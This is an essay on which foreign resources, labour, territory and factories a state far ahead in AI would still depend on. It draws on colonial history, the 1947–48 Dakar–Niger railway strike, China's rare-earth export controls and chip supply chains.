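# What an AI-dominant power would still need from other countries

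## What did empires need from local people, and when did that give them leverage?

An AI-dominant power is a state or bloc so far ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) that no other can match its output or its armed force. None exists in 2026, but the United States, China or a group of allied states could become one. How people elsewhere would fare under one depends partly on whether it would still need anything from them. Past empires ruled large populations with few of their own people, so they relied on local soldiers, clerks, tax collectors and labourers, some of whom could bargain over their terms of service. A power whose machines did most of that work might still want foreign ores and land, factories, customers, data, or other governments' acceptance of its rule, and it would want to avoid damaging resistance. Would any of these give foreign populations the bargaining power that the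 need for their labour once gave some of them?

The history of empire is a reasonable place to start because many imperial rulers had to make terms with people far weaker than themselves. Leverage here means the ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold something the other side needs. Historians use "collaborator", without implying blame, for a member of a ruled population who works for or with the foreign ruler.

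### Robinson's theory of collaboration

The British historian Ronald Robinson explained European empires by looking at the people they ruled, whereas most historians until the 1970s had looked at Europe. In *Non-European foundations of European imperialism* (1972), he asked how a handful of European governors had managed the varied societies of Africa and Asia, and how fairly small nationalist elites later persuaded them to leave. His answer to both questions was collaboration. *Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, summarises his claim that local people who worked with the colonial state helped to create the empires, then to keep them going, and in the end to dissolve them.

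*The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'* (Richens 2009) compares the number of colonial administrators with the number of people they governed, using official staff lists and colonial population records. In the late 1930s, when European rule was at its height, barely 3,000 European administrators governed nearly 90 million Africans in the British, French and Belgian colonies, or about one official for every 30,000 people. Outside the main settler colonies, officials had few other Europeans to draw on. Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, had seven Europeans of any occupation for every 1,000 Africans in the 1930s. The governments in Europe could presumably have sent more officials, but they were unwilling to pay for them. Their need for local help therefore depended on how much they were willing to spend, and the same qualification applies to any dependency a later ruler might have.

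Local people did work that empires lacked the officials to do. They served as soldiers, guards, clerks and interpreters, and they also supplied authority and local knowledge, which were harder to import. A chief whom people already obeyed could collect a tax or settle a land dispute that a foreign officer could not. Richens describes administrators who had little choice but to work through chieftainship and customary law, whether or not this was their government's doctrine. A 1935 report from Sierra Leone recommended that officers trace a people's history and institutions before reorganising it, so that they could set up an authority the people would accept. Where no chief existed, officials created one, but he was of little use unless he fitted local expectations. Intermediaries also knew how local politics and revenue worked, which newcomers did not.

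In return, Indian princes, Muslim emirs and African rulers kept much of their earlier status and many of their privileges, according to *Cooperation and Rebellion*, a section of the textbook *Ways of the World*, and many men found pay, standing and security in European-led armies. Colonial rule therefore rested on many separate exchanges, which could lapse. From the late nineteenth century, colonial states replaced chiefs and other older partners with their own bureaucracy and lost touch with their subjects, which Bührer and colleagues count among the main causes of decolonisation.

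The terms of the exchange also changed as the balance of strength shifted. When the first British diplomats came to Hyderabad, a formally independent state in southern India, in the late eighteenth century, the court regarded them as potential clients or at best as auxiliaries. They had to follow Indo-Persian diplomatic forms, and the Nizam, the ruler, would cooperate only if they provided troops to use against his Indian rivals. Local institutions influenced European conduct most in this early phase, when the Europeans were tiny minorities. Later governments simplified and reshaped those institutions to suit themselves. A dependency that gives leverage at first may therefore give much less a few decades later.

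### The railway strike of 1947–48

Princes and chiefs bargained one at a time, and the value of their cooperation is harder to measure than the effect of a strike. *'Our Strike'* (Cooper, 1996) reconstructs the stoppage that shut down most rail traffic in French West Africa, using police spies' reports, labour inspectors' files and interviews with veterans. The lines ran through Senegal, the Soudan (now Mali), Guinea, the Ivory Coast and Dahomey (now Benin).

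In 1946 the railway employed 478 Europeans, 1,729 Africans in its permanent grades, and 15,726 "auxiliaries". It treated the auxiliaries in many respects as temporary workers, although most served for years and many were highly skilled. The railway gave them no housing or allowances and could fire them for minor offences. The African union wanted permanent status for them and a single scale of pay and benefits for Africans and Frenchmen. In April 1947 it called a three-day strike during a visit by the President of France and the colonial minister, which pressured officials into conceding both demands in principle. In August the railway's board rejected the agreement.

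On 10 October about 17,000 railwaymen and 2,000 wharf workers walked out. Three weeks later, 38 Africans were at work.

The government had expected a short dispute and feared that strikebreaking would provoke something it could not control, so it waited a month before trying to rebuild the workforce. By 2 January the railway had hired 2,416 new workers and 836 strikers had returned, which gave it roughly a quarter of the African staff it said it needed. A naval detachment flown to the Ivory Coast wharfs had never driven the equipment there, and was replaced just as its men were getting used to it. Some 300 railwaymen arrived from France at the end of January, but the drivers among them did not know the steam locomotives still in use in Africa. In mid-February the main line, from Dakar to the Niger, had about a third of its staff and carried 43 per cent of its recent average goods traffic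 and 12 per cent of its passenger traffic. Goods traffic held up better than staffing, presumably because managers put freight first, so the railway depended on the strikers a little less than the headcount suggests.

The strikers had leverage partly because they depended less on their wages than the railway depended on their work. The union had timed the strike for the end of the harvest, when food was most plentiful, and its allies in a railwaymen's cooperative had filled their stores beforehand. The cooperative sold on credit and ended up 1.56 million francs in debt. Merchants in the railway towns gave money, sheep and millet. Many men had relatives who farmed, and the union sent some of them back to their villages. Pierre Pélisson, the head of the labour inspectorate, concluded in January that African strikers had better means of holding out than strikers in France, because their roots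 in the countryside were deeper and their needs less pressing.

The strike ended on 19 March 1948, after just over five months, on terms that the newly arrived High Commissioner, Paul Béchard, had put together. The union won a 20 per cent wage rise, fifteen days' leave for family events, and an earlier starting date for the auxiliaries' new pay than either the railway or an arbitrator had offered. Nobody faced punishment for striking. The railway took back its permanent staff and, in principle, all the striking auxiliaries, subject to a later cut in numbers. Béchard sided with the railway on the two most expensive demands, which were housing for everyone and a cost-of-living allowance at the same high rate for all ranks. The strikers got no pay for the months they were on strike.

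The railway then laid off 1,133 workers in August 1948 and 380 in September, after long negotiation with the union over each list. But the share of the workforce in permanent grades rose from around 12 per cent before the strike to over 31 per cent by 1950, and an official review in 1952 estimated that auxiliaries' pay had risen by 77 per cent since 1948. These were large gains for people whom the railway had treated as disposable, though they fell well short of a transfer of power, which nobody in the dispute had formally requested.

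### Objections to the theory, and the replies

Robinson's critics doubt that "collaboration" is the right word for rule that rested on force. David Landes, an economic historian, argued in *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (1981) that a disparity of power invites exploitation, that someone will always accept the invitation, and that reasons can be found afterwards. On this view, the distribution of power explains the timing and extent of empires, and local consent matters far less. Bührer and colleagues, who defend a revised form of Robinson's theory, concede that colonial states usually tried to enforce cooperation by violence when it failed, and that European agents extracted declarations of consent under duress to show to rival powers and their own governments. They also consider even "forced cooperation" too mild a term for slavery. But they argue that the colonial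 state stayed weak despite its violence, which left local people room for manoeuvre in all but extreme situations.

Landes's argument is about who conquers whom, and Robinson's is about what a conqueror with 3,000 officials must do afterward, so both can be right about the same empire.

The railway's history suggests, however, that the reply understates the objection about force. In 1938 auxiliaries at Thiès, the main railway junction in Senegal, had also tried to shut the line down. Soldiers shot six of them dead, and the labour movement was almost inactive until the end of the war. The railway needed its workers in 1938 as it did in 1947, but by 1947 the union was united and well prepared, and French politics had changed. France had abolished forced labour and was telling the world that its colonies belonged to a union of equals. Officials discussed arresting the strike leaders, putting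 the strikers under military discipline and evicting them from railway housing. They did prosecute some leaders, though the main one, Ibrahima Sarr, never served his short sentence, and they never carried out the evictions. Cooper attributes much of this restraint to fear of discrediting the new labour policy. The strikers' leverage therefore came from both the railway's need for them and the government's reluctance to use the coercive measures it had. An assessment based only on the need will overstate what workers could get.

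Another criticism of Robinson's model is that it focuses on elites. It divides the colonial world into colonisers and colonised and describes bargains between the leaders of each side, leaving out the interpreters, guards, women and poor people who also dealt with the colonial state. It can also hide how far a collaborator's interests diverged from those of his neighbours. Ghulam Husain Khan came from a family that had served the Mughal and Bengal governments, and in the 1770s he offered his services to the British. He also described how the misrule of the East India Company, the trading company that governed Bengal, was draining the province's wealth at the expense of nobles and common people alike. He benefited from providing something the British wanted, but most Bengalis gained nothing from the arrangement. Bührer and colleagues widen the theory to include ordinary people and prefer the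 word "cooperation", since readers in France, Germany and the former colonies associate "collaboration" with treason. They keep the older word for people who served an empire knowing that it would wreck their own society.

Scholars influenced by Edward Said's *Orientalism* raised a different doubt about Robinson's account. If Europeans saw colonised peoples only through their own fantasies, they could hardly have done the informed bargaining he described. Jürgen Osterhammel, a historian of global empires, finds it wholly implausible that so few people with so little money expanded so far without understanding the societies they were entering. The figures for Africa support him, since a government with one official for 30,000 people could misunderstand a great deal but still had to know which local people to pay.

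### Four questions to ask of any dependency

If these corrections are right, being needed is only the first condition of leverage. Four questions together form a test of leverage for any dependency, whether on labour, copper or a treaty signature.

Neither side's claims are good evidence of whether an empire needed what local people supplied, because rulers and employers have reason to understate the need and the other side has reason to exaggerate it. During the strike, the railway announced that it could manage with 13,500 workers instead of 17,000. When it had to list the necessary jobs in June 1948, under challenge from the union, it arrived at 14,748. About one job in eight had been dispensable, and threatening to withhold that labour would have achieved little.

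Local people's leverage depended partly on whether they could withhold what an empire needed, and for how long. The strikers on the Dakar–Niger line had food, credit and daily meetings at which waverers faced their colleagues, and they held out to the end. The Ivory Coast branch gave up in early January, after a faction of its officers took advantage of their leader's absence. An enslaved worker may be just as necessary as a striking engine driver but has almost no way to stop work and survive.

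Local people's leverage depends on how hard it is to replace or seize what they provide. The railway tried replacing the strikers, with the results described above. Seizure would have meant conscripting them, which would have been politically damaging. The difficulty of both options changes over time. Cooper suggests that the trouble French drivers had with African steam engines may have helped persuade the railway to switch to diesel sooner. A ruler who has been badly hurt by a dependency has a strong reason to remove it before the next dispute, so using leverage can cause it to end sooner.

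Who benefits from an empire's need depends on who controls the thing it needs. In the 1930s chiefs in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, organised farmers to hold back their cocoa, which took an authority that scattered growers lacked. In the Ivory Coast, the party of the leading politician, Félix Houphouët-Boigny, had grown out of a group of cocoa planters. A railway strike at harvest time hurt the planters badly, and French officials credited him with persuading the Ivory Coast railwaymen to go back to work. Even something vital and hard to replace will do little for a population if the few people who control it can make a private bargain, or if they want different things. Richens notes that governing through chiefs also tended to turn opposition inward. An official in the Gold Coast reported in 1930 that any disturbances there were always faction fights.

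The railwaymen of 1947 did well on all four counts but still lost on housing and allowances. Most colonial subjects did badly on at least one count.

### What automation would change

Local workers had leverage because foreign rulers could not bring enough workers of their own, and machines may remove that limit. Under broad automation, when machines do nearly all mental and physical work more cheaply than people, it seems an AI-dominant power could run a railway in a distant country without hiring anyone who lived there. It might still choose to employ local people, but they could no longer stop the trains by refusing to work.

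Before that point there would probably be a transition in which AI does most mental work but factories, mines and transport still need people. Clerks and tax assessors would lose their leverage over the foreign ruler, while miners and locomotive fitters would keep theirs, at least until robots became good and cheap enough to replace them. Manual workers might also lose their organisers. Sarr and most of the committee he installed to run the railway union were clerks, and they planned the strike, wrote its demands and toured the depots. If AI had already replaced the railway's clerks, the manual workers would have had to find organisers elsewhere.

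As of October 2026, the world has not yet reached the transition. AI systems do a growing share of programming, writing and analysis, mostly with people setting the tasks and checking the results. Robots do repetitive work well in warehouses and factories built around them, but they cannot yet take over the varied physical work of mines, ports, farms and building sites, or keep their own supply chains running without human mechanics and electricians. Every state that hopes to lead in AI therefore still relies on many people it does not govern. Those people have the kind of leverage the railwaymen had, wherever they are organised enough to use it.

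## Would the dominant power need foreign raw materials and territory?

Automation may end an AI-dominant power's need for foreign miners, but it will not change where copper, cobalt and rare earths are found. A state without a deposit must buy from a country that has one, find a substitute, or take the deposit by force. Refineries, unlike deposits, can be built in new places, but they are hard to copy because they depend on long experience and specialised equipment. AI might help other countries acquire both.

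### Ore and refining

Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, show how far a country's need for foreign ore can differ from its need for foreign refining. They are fairly common in the earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine, and they are hard to separate because they are chemically similar. Their main use by value is in permanent magnets for electric cars, wind turbines, weapons and data centres. Producers crush and concentrate the ore, separate it into individual oxides, turn the oxides into metals and alloys, and make the alloys into magnets.

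According to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, in 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 per cent, and made 94 per cent of the most widely used type of permanent magnet. In 2005 it made only about half of those magnets. China gained the additional share by building factories, so this dependence is mostly on its industry and much less on its mineral deposits.

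A newcomer to refining faces high costs. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that a refinery outside the leading producing countries costs from 20 to more than 150 per cent more to build, and about 50 per cent more to run. Few firms outside China make the machinery, and delivery can take several years. Operators must then adjust the process until the product passes customers' tests. Newcomers also lack some basic data on separating the elements, and much of what Chinese engineers know about making magnets comes from practice.

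An AI-dominant power would be well placed to close these gaps, since modelling a chemical separation, designing machinery and tuning a process are largely mental work. During the transition it would still need people to build the refining plants, so it might depend on foreign refining for some years. It could depend on foreign ore for much longer, but only for minerals it lacked at home.

Which minerals the dominant power would need from abroad depends on who it is. The United States would initially need Chinese refining. China would not, but it imports most of its iron ore and much of its copper ore. A bloc of allied states would have more of the needed minerals within its borders, as long as its members stayed together.

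### China's export controls, 2025–26

In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. VOA (2026), the American state broadcaster, reported that observers saw the ban as retaliation for tighter American limits on chip technology. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven heavy rare earths and the compounds, metals and magnets that contain them.

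Exports fell sharply in April and May. Some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut output or temporarily closed factories, and prices in Europe rose to as much as six times those in China, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). China eventually granted licences and trade recovered.

Meanwhile many magnet makers had been reworking their products to use holmium, a rare earth that the April rules did not cover. On 9 October China restricted this workaround by adding holmium and four other elements to the list. It also restricted the equipment and technology for processing rare earths, which newcomers needed for their own plants. From 1 December, the new rules would have required a Chinese licence even for goods made abroad, if certain Chinese materials accounted for more than 0.1 per cent of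 their value or if the maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology.

The IEA estimates that full enforcement of China's rare earth export controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, with potential losses of more than $1.5 trillion in each of the United States and Europe. These figures count the value of goods that depend on rare earths, so the actual loss would be that large only if manufacturers found no way to adapt.

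Most of the October rules had yet to take effect when Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China agreed to suspend them for a year. It would also issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, according to a White House fact sheet reported by Fortune (2025). Washington halved a 20 per cent tariff linked to fentanyl, which cut its overall tariff on Chinese goods from about 57 to 47 per cent, VOV World reported. For a year from 10 November, it also suspended its action against Chinese shipping and a rule that extended American export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). China kept its April controls, which Semafor, in *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025), took as a sign that it meant to keep a valuable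 bargaining chip.

The truce has since continued through short extensions. On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension of the October rules to 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Later that month it extended the suspension of its December 2024 ban to 27 January. General licensing rules and a ban on sales to the American military remain in force. The United States again held off its shipping measures and renewed 178 tariff exclusions for Chinese goods, according to The National, while its officials complained that China had not fully kept its promises on minerals.

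China passes all four parts of the test. Foreign factories needed its magnets, a ministry could stop the supply by refusing licences, replacements were years away, and no rival could seize refineries from a nuclear power. It is harder to say how much China gained from the minerals alone, because the two governments negotiated tariffs, soybeans, port fees and chip rules in the same deal. But Washington gave up measures it had justified on national security grounds, and the timing suggests that the October rules were a large part of the reason.

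The holder in this case was the other leading AI power, with a vast home market and industries that had spent decades taking over the trade. Its success is weak evidence of what a poor country with a large deposit could achieve. Among those that have tried, the Democratic Republic of the Congo has set quotas on cobalt exports, and Zimbabwe and Mozambique have restricted lithium and graphite, as Anadolu reported in *Why the IEA says critical minerals have become a $6.5 trillion economic* (2026). Cobalt prices rose by about 130 per cent between January 2025 and April 2026, probably in part because of the quotas. A higher price is useful, but it is a smaller gain than a change in a great power's tariffs and export rules.

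### How much damage the loss of a small input can do

Rare earths make up less than 1 per cent of a car's value, and tripling their price would add only 0.1 per cent to its cost, by the IEA's estimate. But carmakers stopped production when they could not get rare earths. Whether a shortage would hurt a whole economy in the same way depends on how easily firms can find substitutes.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. At zero, inputs must be used in fixed proportions. A country that lost 30 per cent of its car engines would make 30 per cent fewer cars, however cheap the engines were. At an elasticity of 1, substitution is easier, and the loss of output is roughly the size of the cut multiplied by the input's share of costs. A 30 per cent cut in an input with a 1 per cent share reduces output by only about 0.4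 per cent.

Most real cases lie between these two. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, work through them with a production function, which is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. In theirs the elasticity stays the same however large the cut is. For an input with a 1 per cent cost share, and with all other inputs unchanged, it reduces to

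Y = [0.01 × g^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.99]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where Y is output compared with its level before the cut, g is the fraction of the input that remains, and σ is the elasticity. Take a 30 per cent cut, so that g is 0.7, and an elasticity of 0.1. The first exponent is −9, and 0.7 to the power −9 is about 24.8. Multiplying by 0.01 and adding 0.99 gives 1.238. Raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.977, so output falls by 2.3 per cent. The same steps give the other values below.

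| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost after a 20% cut | After a 30% cut | After a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11% | 36% |
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

A little substitution helps a great deal when the cut in supply is moderate. With a 20 per cent cut, raising the elasticity of substitution from zero to 0.05 reduces the loss from 20 per cent to 2.7 per cent. But the loss grows much faster than the cut. At an elasticity of 0.05, raising the cut from 20 to 30 per cent roughly quadruples the loss. A country that supplies a fifth of a mineral can therefore do little harm alone, but one that supplies nine-tenths can do a great deal. Several small suppliers could match it only by acting together.

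The input's share of costs also matters, though less. If it were 2 per cent instead of 1, the 20 per cent cut would reduce output by 4.5 per cent at an elasticity of 0.05.

Elasticities also depend on how long users have to adjust and on the scale of measurement. A glassworks cannot switch its furnace from gas to oil overnight, but some have done it given time. A single factory may have no substitute for an input while the country as a whole does, because the factory's customers can import the finished product. Moll and colleagues suggest that industrialists so often believe a cut would be ruinous because they correctly see the danger to their own plants and wrongly extend it to the whole economy, although some may also exaggerate to get help from the state.

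### Germany's loss of Russian gas

Germany became a test of these ideas in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Germany was buying about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia and had no terminal of its own for importing liquefied gas by ship. In March, *What if?*, by Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, forecast that ending Russian energy imports would reduce German output by 0.5 to 3 per cent in the short run. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12 per cent. The head of BASF, the chemical company, asked whether Germans knowingly wanted to destroy their entire economy.

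Russia began cutting supplies through its main gas pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany used about 20 per cent less gas than in previous years, with industry cutting its use by 26 per cent and households by 17 per cent. Production in energy-intensive sectors such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20 per cent, but the damage did not spread far down the supply chain because firms could import materials that take a lot of gas to make, such as ammonia. Brookings' *The power of substitution* (2023) explains that the government helped by tying its payments to households and businesses to their past gas use, so recipients still saved money by using less. Germany's economic output grew by close to 2 per cent in 2022, but it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

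The forecasts of 6 to 12 per cent were clearly too high, but it is less certain that Bachmann and colleagues were right. Moll and Schularick, who later judged that team's forecast a success, had helped to write it, and they acknowledge that we cannot tell from actual growth how much the economy would have grown with Russian gas. Geerolf argues in *The “Baqaee-Farhi approach” and a Russian gas embargo* that the forecasters' methods were strongly biased towards finding small losses. Some economists have since put the cost of the energy crisis at about 4 per cent of a year's output, and real wages fell steeply in 2022. A 4 per cent loss would be above the range that Bachmann and colleagues forecast, but only a third of the highest forecast of 12 per cent.

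Magnet buyers would find a similar cutoff harder to manage. Germany lost more than half of its gas supply but had to cut its use by only a fifth, because Norway, the United States and others could sell it more. A country cut off from Chinese magnets would find few other sellers, so it would be closer to the right-hand column of the table.

Russia seems to have gained more from threatening to cut off Germany's gas than from actually doing it. While Germany still feared a cutoff, its government kept buying Russian gas and, in the view of many observers, was slower to support Ukraine. Moll and colleagues calculate that if supplies had stopped completely at the end of March 2022, German gas stores would still have been about 25 per cent full after the following winter. The government had given in to a danger it overestimated. An AI-dominant power could presumably estimate its own exposure more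 accurately, which would make it harder for foreign suppliers to bluff. They would still have leverage if they controlled a real bottleneck.

### Substitutes for foreign minerals

A stockpile is the quickest protection. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could hold a year's worth of exposed imports of magnet rare earths for a net running cost of around $200 million a year. For 11 high-risk materials together, the cost is under $900 million a year, according to The Tribune's *Global critical mineral concentration and export controls puts USD 6.5 trillion industry* (2026). These are small sums for a great power. The United States has begun a stockpile called Project Vault, backed by the largest loan its Export-Import Bank has ever made, according to CSIS's *Critical Minerals Ministerial Introduces New International Cooperation Strategy*.

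A one-year stockpile would run out long before a new mine opened, because new rare-earth mines take about eight years on average to go from announcement to production. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would take around $60 billion of investment over a decade. Supply is diversifying, but slowly. The leading country's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025, and could reach 70 per cent by 2035 if planned projects open on time, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). Magnet production is further behind, as the factories planned outside China would use only about a third of the rare earths that mines outside China are likely to produce by 2035.

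Investors are also wary of new mineral producers because a dominant supplier can let prices fall until its new competitors close. American officials have proposed a trading bloc with minimum prices for minerals, and in February 2026 representatives of 55 foreign governments and partners came to Washington to discuss supply. At the same time, the United States launched a forum for joint mineral projects, separate from Pax Silica, its grouping for AI supply chains. The United States needs these partners because it consumes only 1.7 per cent of the world's rare earths, too little to support a new industry through its own purchases. A state that needs allies as fellow customers has some reason to treat them well, even if they mine nothing themselves.

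Users can also manage with less. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan worked with its manufacturers to reduce demand, which is now 30 per cent below its 2010 level. The IEA estimates that recycling could reduce the need for newly mined rare earths by up to 35 per cent by 2050. Most of the scrap now comes from magnet factories in China, but old car motors and wind turbines will provide more elsewhere.

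The Pacific seabed between Hawaii and Mexico is another source. It holds nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, and no state owns it. An AI-dominant power could collect the nodules without any population's permission, though many governments would regard this as a breach of the law of the sea. The technology is at the trial stage, and commercial mining is difficult at depths of some 4,000 to 6,000 metres. Asteroids are a far more distant prospect. NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft left Earth in 2016 and brought back about 120 grams of asteroid material in 2023.

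AI could shorten many of these delays by helping to find deposits, design magnets that need fewer scarce elements, and run plants that now require experienced operators. Cheap machine labour would also make poorer domestic ores worth mining. AI could do less to speed up sinking a shaft or testing a new alloy over years of use, at least until robots do most physical work.

Broad automation might, however, raise the value of raw materials even as it made them easier to extract. Suppose that machines multiplied every other input tenfold while the supply of one mineral stayed the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the lower value in the table, the mineral's share of costs would rise from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. This probably overstates the effect, because higher prices would bring more mining and more substitutes. Still, a dominant power could come to need more of a mineral than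 its own deposits can supply. The IEA already expects copper supply to stay below demand through 2035, with a shortfall of around 25 per cent of demand, according to Anadolu. Countries with large copper deposits might then have more to sell in a highly automated world than they do now.

### Bases, cables and sea routes

Some places are valuable because of their position. A military base near a possible war lets aircraft and ships arrive sooner and stay longer. Undersea cables carry nearly all the data that passes between continents, and each one has to come ashore somewhere. Satellites in low orbits are out of sight of any single ground station for most of the day, so their operators need several stations, preferably including one near a pole. Ships save days or weeks by using straits and canals that a few countries border or own. The choice of sites for data centres depends more on electricity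 and permits than on position. There is no sign that an AI-dominant power would want land for settlers, as some colonial powers did.

Automation would reduce some of these needs. Drones with longer ranges need fewer airfields, satellites can relay data to one another, and a base without people needs no housing. But automated forces would still need fuel, repairs and secure communications. Location would also still matter, since a radar that detects missiles crossing the Arctic works best in the far north.

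A country that hosts such a site can ask the foreign power to leave, as the Philippines did. The United States had used Clark Air Base and the naval base at Subic Bay under a 1947 agreement. In 1991 the two governments negotiated a treaty that would have kept Subic open for another ten years, for about $203 million a year. On 16 September the Philippine Senate voted 12 to 11 against it. The United States had already decided to abandon Clark, which Mount Pinatubo's eruption had buried in ash that June, and it left Subic in November 1992.

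The United States lost a large and well-placed repair yard with a skilled, inexpensive Filipino workforce. It moved the work to Singapore, Japan and Guam, and remained the strongest naval power in the Pacific. The Philippines lost the rent and many jobs. In 1995 it found that China had built on Mischief Reef, in waters the Philippines claims. In 1999 it approved an agreement on visits by American forces, and a 2014 agreement gave them access to Philippine bases. Whether an American fleet at Subic would have deterred China is disputed, but the Philippines plainly came to miss the American presence as well.

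The United States kept about 1,000 troops in Niger and had spent about $110 million on a drone base at Agadez, which it used to watch armed groups across the Sahel. In March 2024 Niger's military government, which had taken power in a coup the previous July, ended the agreement that allowed the troops to stay, and the last of them left by September. The United States lost its main surveillance post in the region and had to look for partners on the West African coast. The loss made its work against jihadist groups harder but did not reduce its military strength elsewhere.

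In both cases the United States could have stayed by force but chose to leave. The weaker side's leverage came partly from the stronger side's restraint, as it did when French officials decided against evicting the railway strikers. A host's right to refuse gives it much less leverage against a power that does not accept that right. How much less depends on whether the power would gain more than it lost by seizing and holding a site.

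The dispute over Greenland has tested that restraint. The island is part of the Kingdom of Denmark and has about 57,000 inhabitants. A 1951 defence agreement allows the United States to keep forces there, and those at Pituffik, in the north-west, watch for missiles and track satellites. Trump has nevertheless demanded ownership. In January 2026 he threatened eight European countries with tariffs over the issue. Later that month he ruled out force, and he dropped the tariff threat after he and Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, agreed on what Trump called the framework of a future deal. Denmark and Greenland said they would discuss security but not sovereignty, and the three governments then held talks.

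The United States already had most of the military access it said it needed. Ownership would mainly have added protection against a future Danish or Greenlandic government changing its mind, as the Philippine Senate had. A strong state may therefore want to own a site so that it no longer needs the host's consent, which means the host's leverage can itself become a reason for annexation.

### Who gains from the leverage

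Some 17,000 men had to strike to stop the railway in French West Africa, and most of the gains went to them, whereas a ministry can ban exports by issuing a notice. Under broad automation, a mine would need hardly any local workers, so the benefits of threatening to close it would go first to whoever could sign or cancel the licence, which might be an elected government, a ruling family or a group of military officers. Oil-producing countries have long had this problem.

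The recent cases fit this pattern. China's government decided what to ask for at Busan, and the lower American tariffs presumably helped Chinese exporters and some of their workers. The officers in Niger did not consult parliament because they had suspended it. Filipino senators answered to voters, but the people who had worked at Subic lost their jobs whether or not they agreed with the vote. A 2009 law gave Greenland's elected local government control over minerals and allowed Greenlanders to choose independence. This gives residents an unusually direct say, as long as stronger states respect the law.

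People who hold no office can sometimes withhold land or access. In October 2023 Panama's government approved a new contract for Cobre Panamá, a foreign-owned mine that produced about 1 per cent of the world's copper. Protesters blocked roads across the country for weeks, and fishermen used small boats to block supplies to the mine's port. At the end of November the Supreme Court ruled the contract unconstitutional, and the government ordered the mine to close. Most of the protesters had never worked at the mine, so replacing its workers with robots would not have weakened the protests. But the protesters' success did depend on a court that would rule against the government and on police who did not clear every road.

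## Would the dominant power need foreign factories and data centres?

An AI-dominant power could probably design medicines, robots and weapons much faster than it could make them. A new drug needs a laboratory to synthesise it, patients willing to try it, and a plant to produce it in quantity. A new robot needs motors, machine tools and electricity. Other countries already have much of this capacity, and using theirs may be quicker than building more at home. AI also depends on foreign factories, because the chips that run the most capable models come largely from Taiwan and South Korea.

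### Why cheap thinking makes factories more valuable

The production formula used to calculate the cost of losing a mineral can also be used to estimate the effect of abundant mental work. Consider an economy that spends half its money on mental work and half on physical capacity, meaning plant, tools, manual labour and energy, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two. If machines multiply the mental work tenfold while physical capacity stays the same, output rises by about 82 per cent. A hundredfold increase raises output by 98 per cent, and no increase in mental work alone can more than double it. After the tenfold increase, adding 10 per cent to physical capacity raises output by over three times as much as it would have before.

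These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the elasticity for AI much more capable than today's. If the elasticity is 1 or above, the ceiling on output disappears. But as long as thinking is an imperfect substitute for factories, more thinking makes each factory worth more.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, bases a strategy for middle powers on this effect. Middle powers are advanced economies other than the United States and China, such as Japan, Germany and South Korea. He describes AI as a multiplier of a country's existing industry and armed force, so it has more to multiply in an ally with more factories. He advises middle-power governments to look for bottlenecks, which are production steps that few can perform and that others cannot quickly replace, and to use cheap American or Chinese AI to strengthen their hold on them. He advises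 against racing to build their own leading models. His candidates for bottlenecks include the chip supply chain, robotics and high-quality manufacturing.

### Making an AI chip

No country can make advanced AI chips alone. American companies such as Nvidia design most of them. Production starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, which the factory covers with a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. Japanese companies supply about half of the world's wafers and most of its photoresist. A lithography machine then projects the pattern of the circuits onto the coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. The factory etches the pattern, adds new material and repeats the cycle dozens of times over about three months.

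Most of this work happens in Taiwan. TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, had a record 72.5 per cent of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) lists Samsung of South Korea second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent. These figures cover all kinds of chips, and TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is probably higher.

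An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives South Korea's SK hynix 50 per cent of second-quarter revenue from this memory, Samsung 33 per cent and the American company Micron 18 per cent (figures are rounded). Micron makes most of its memory in Asia. A packaging plant, usually in Taiwan, then joins the memory to the processor.

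One quarter earlier, SK hynix had 58 per cent and Samsung 21. Buyers can evidently shift a lot of business between the two within months, so neither company could demand much on its own. South Korea's government could demand more, because it could refuse export licences to both. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is a distant alternative. It had 9 per cent of the wider market for working memory in the third quarter, and analysts expect that share to fall as the Korean companies ship their next generation, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

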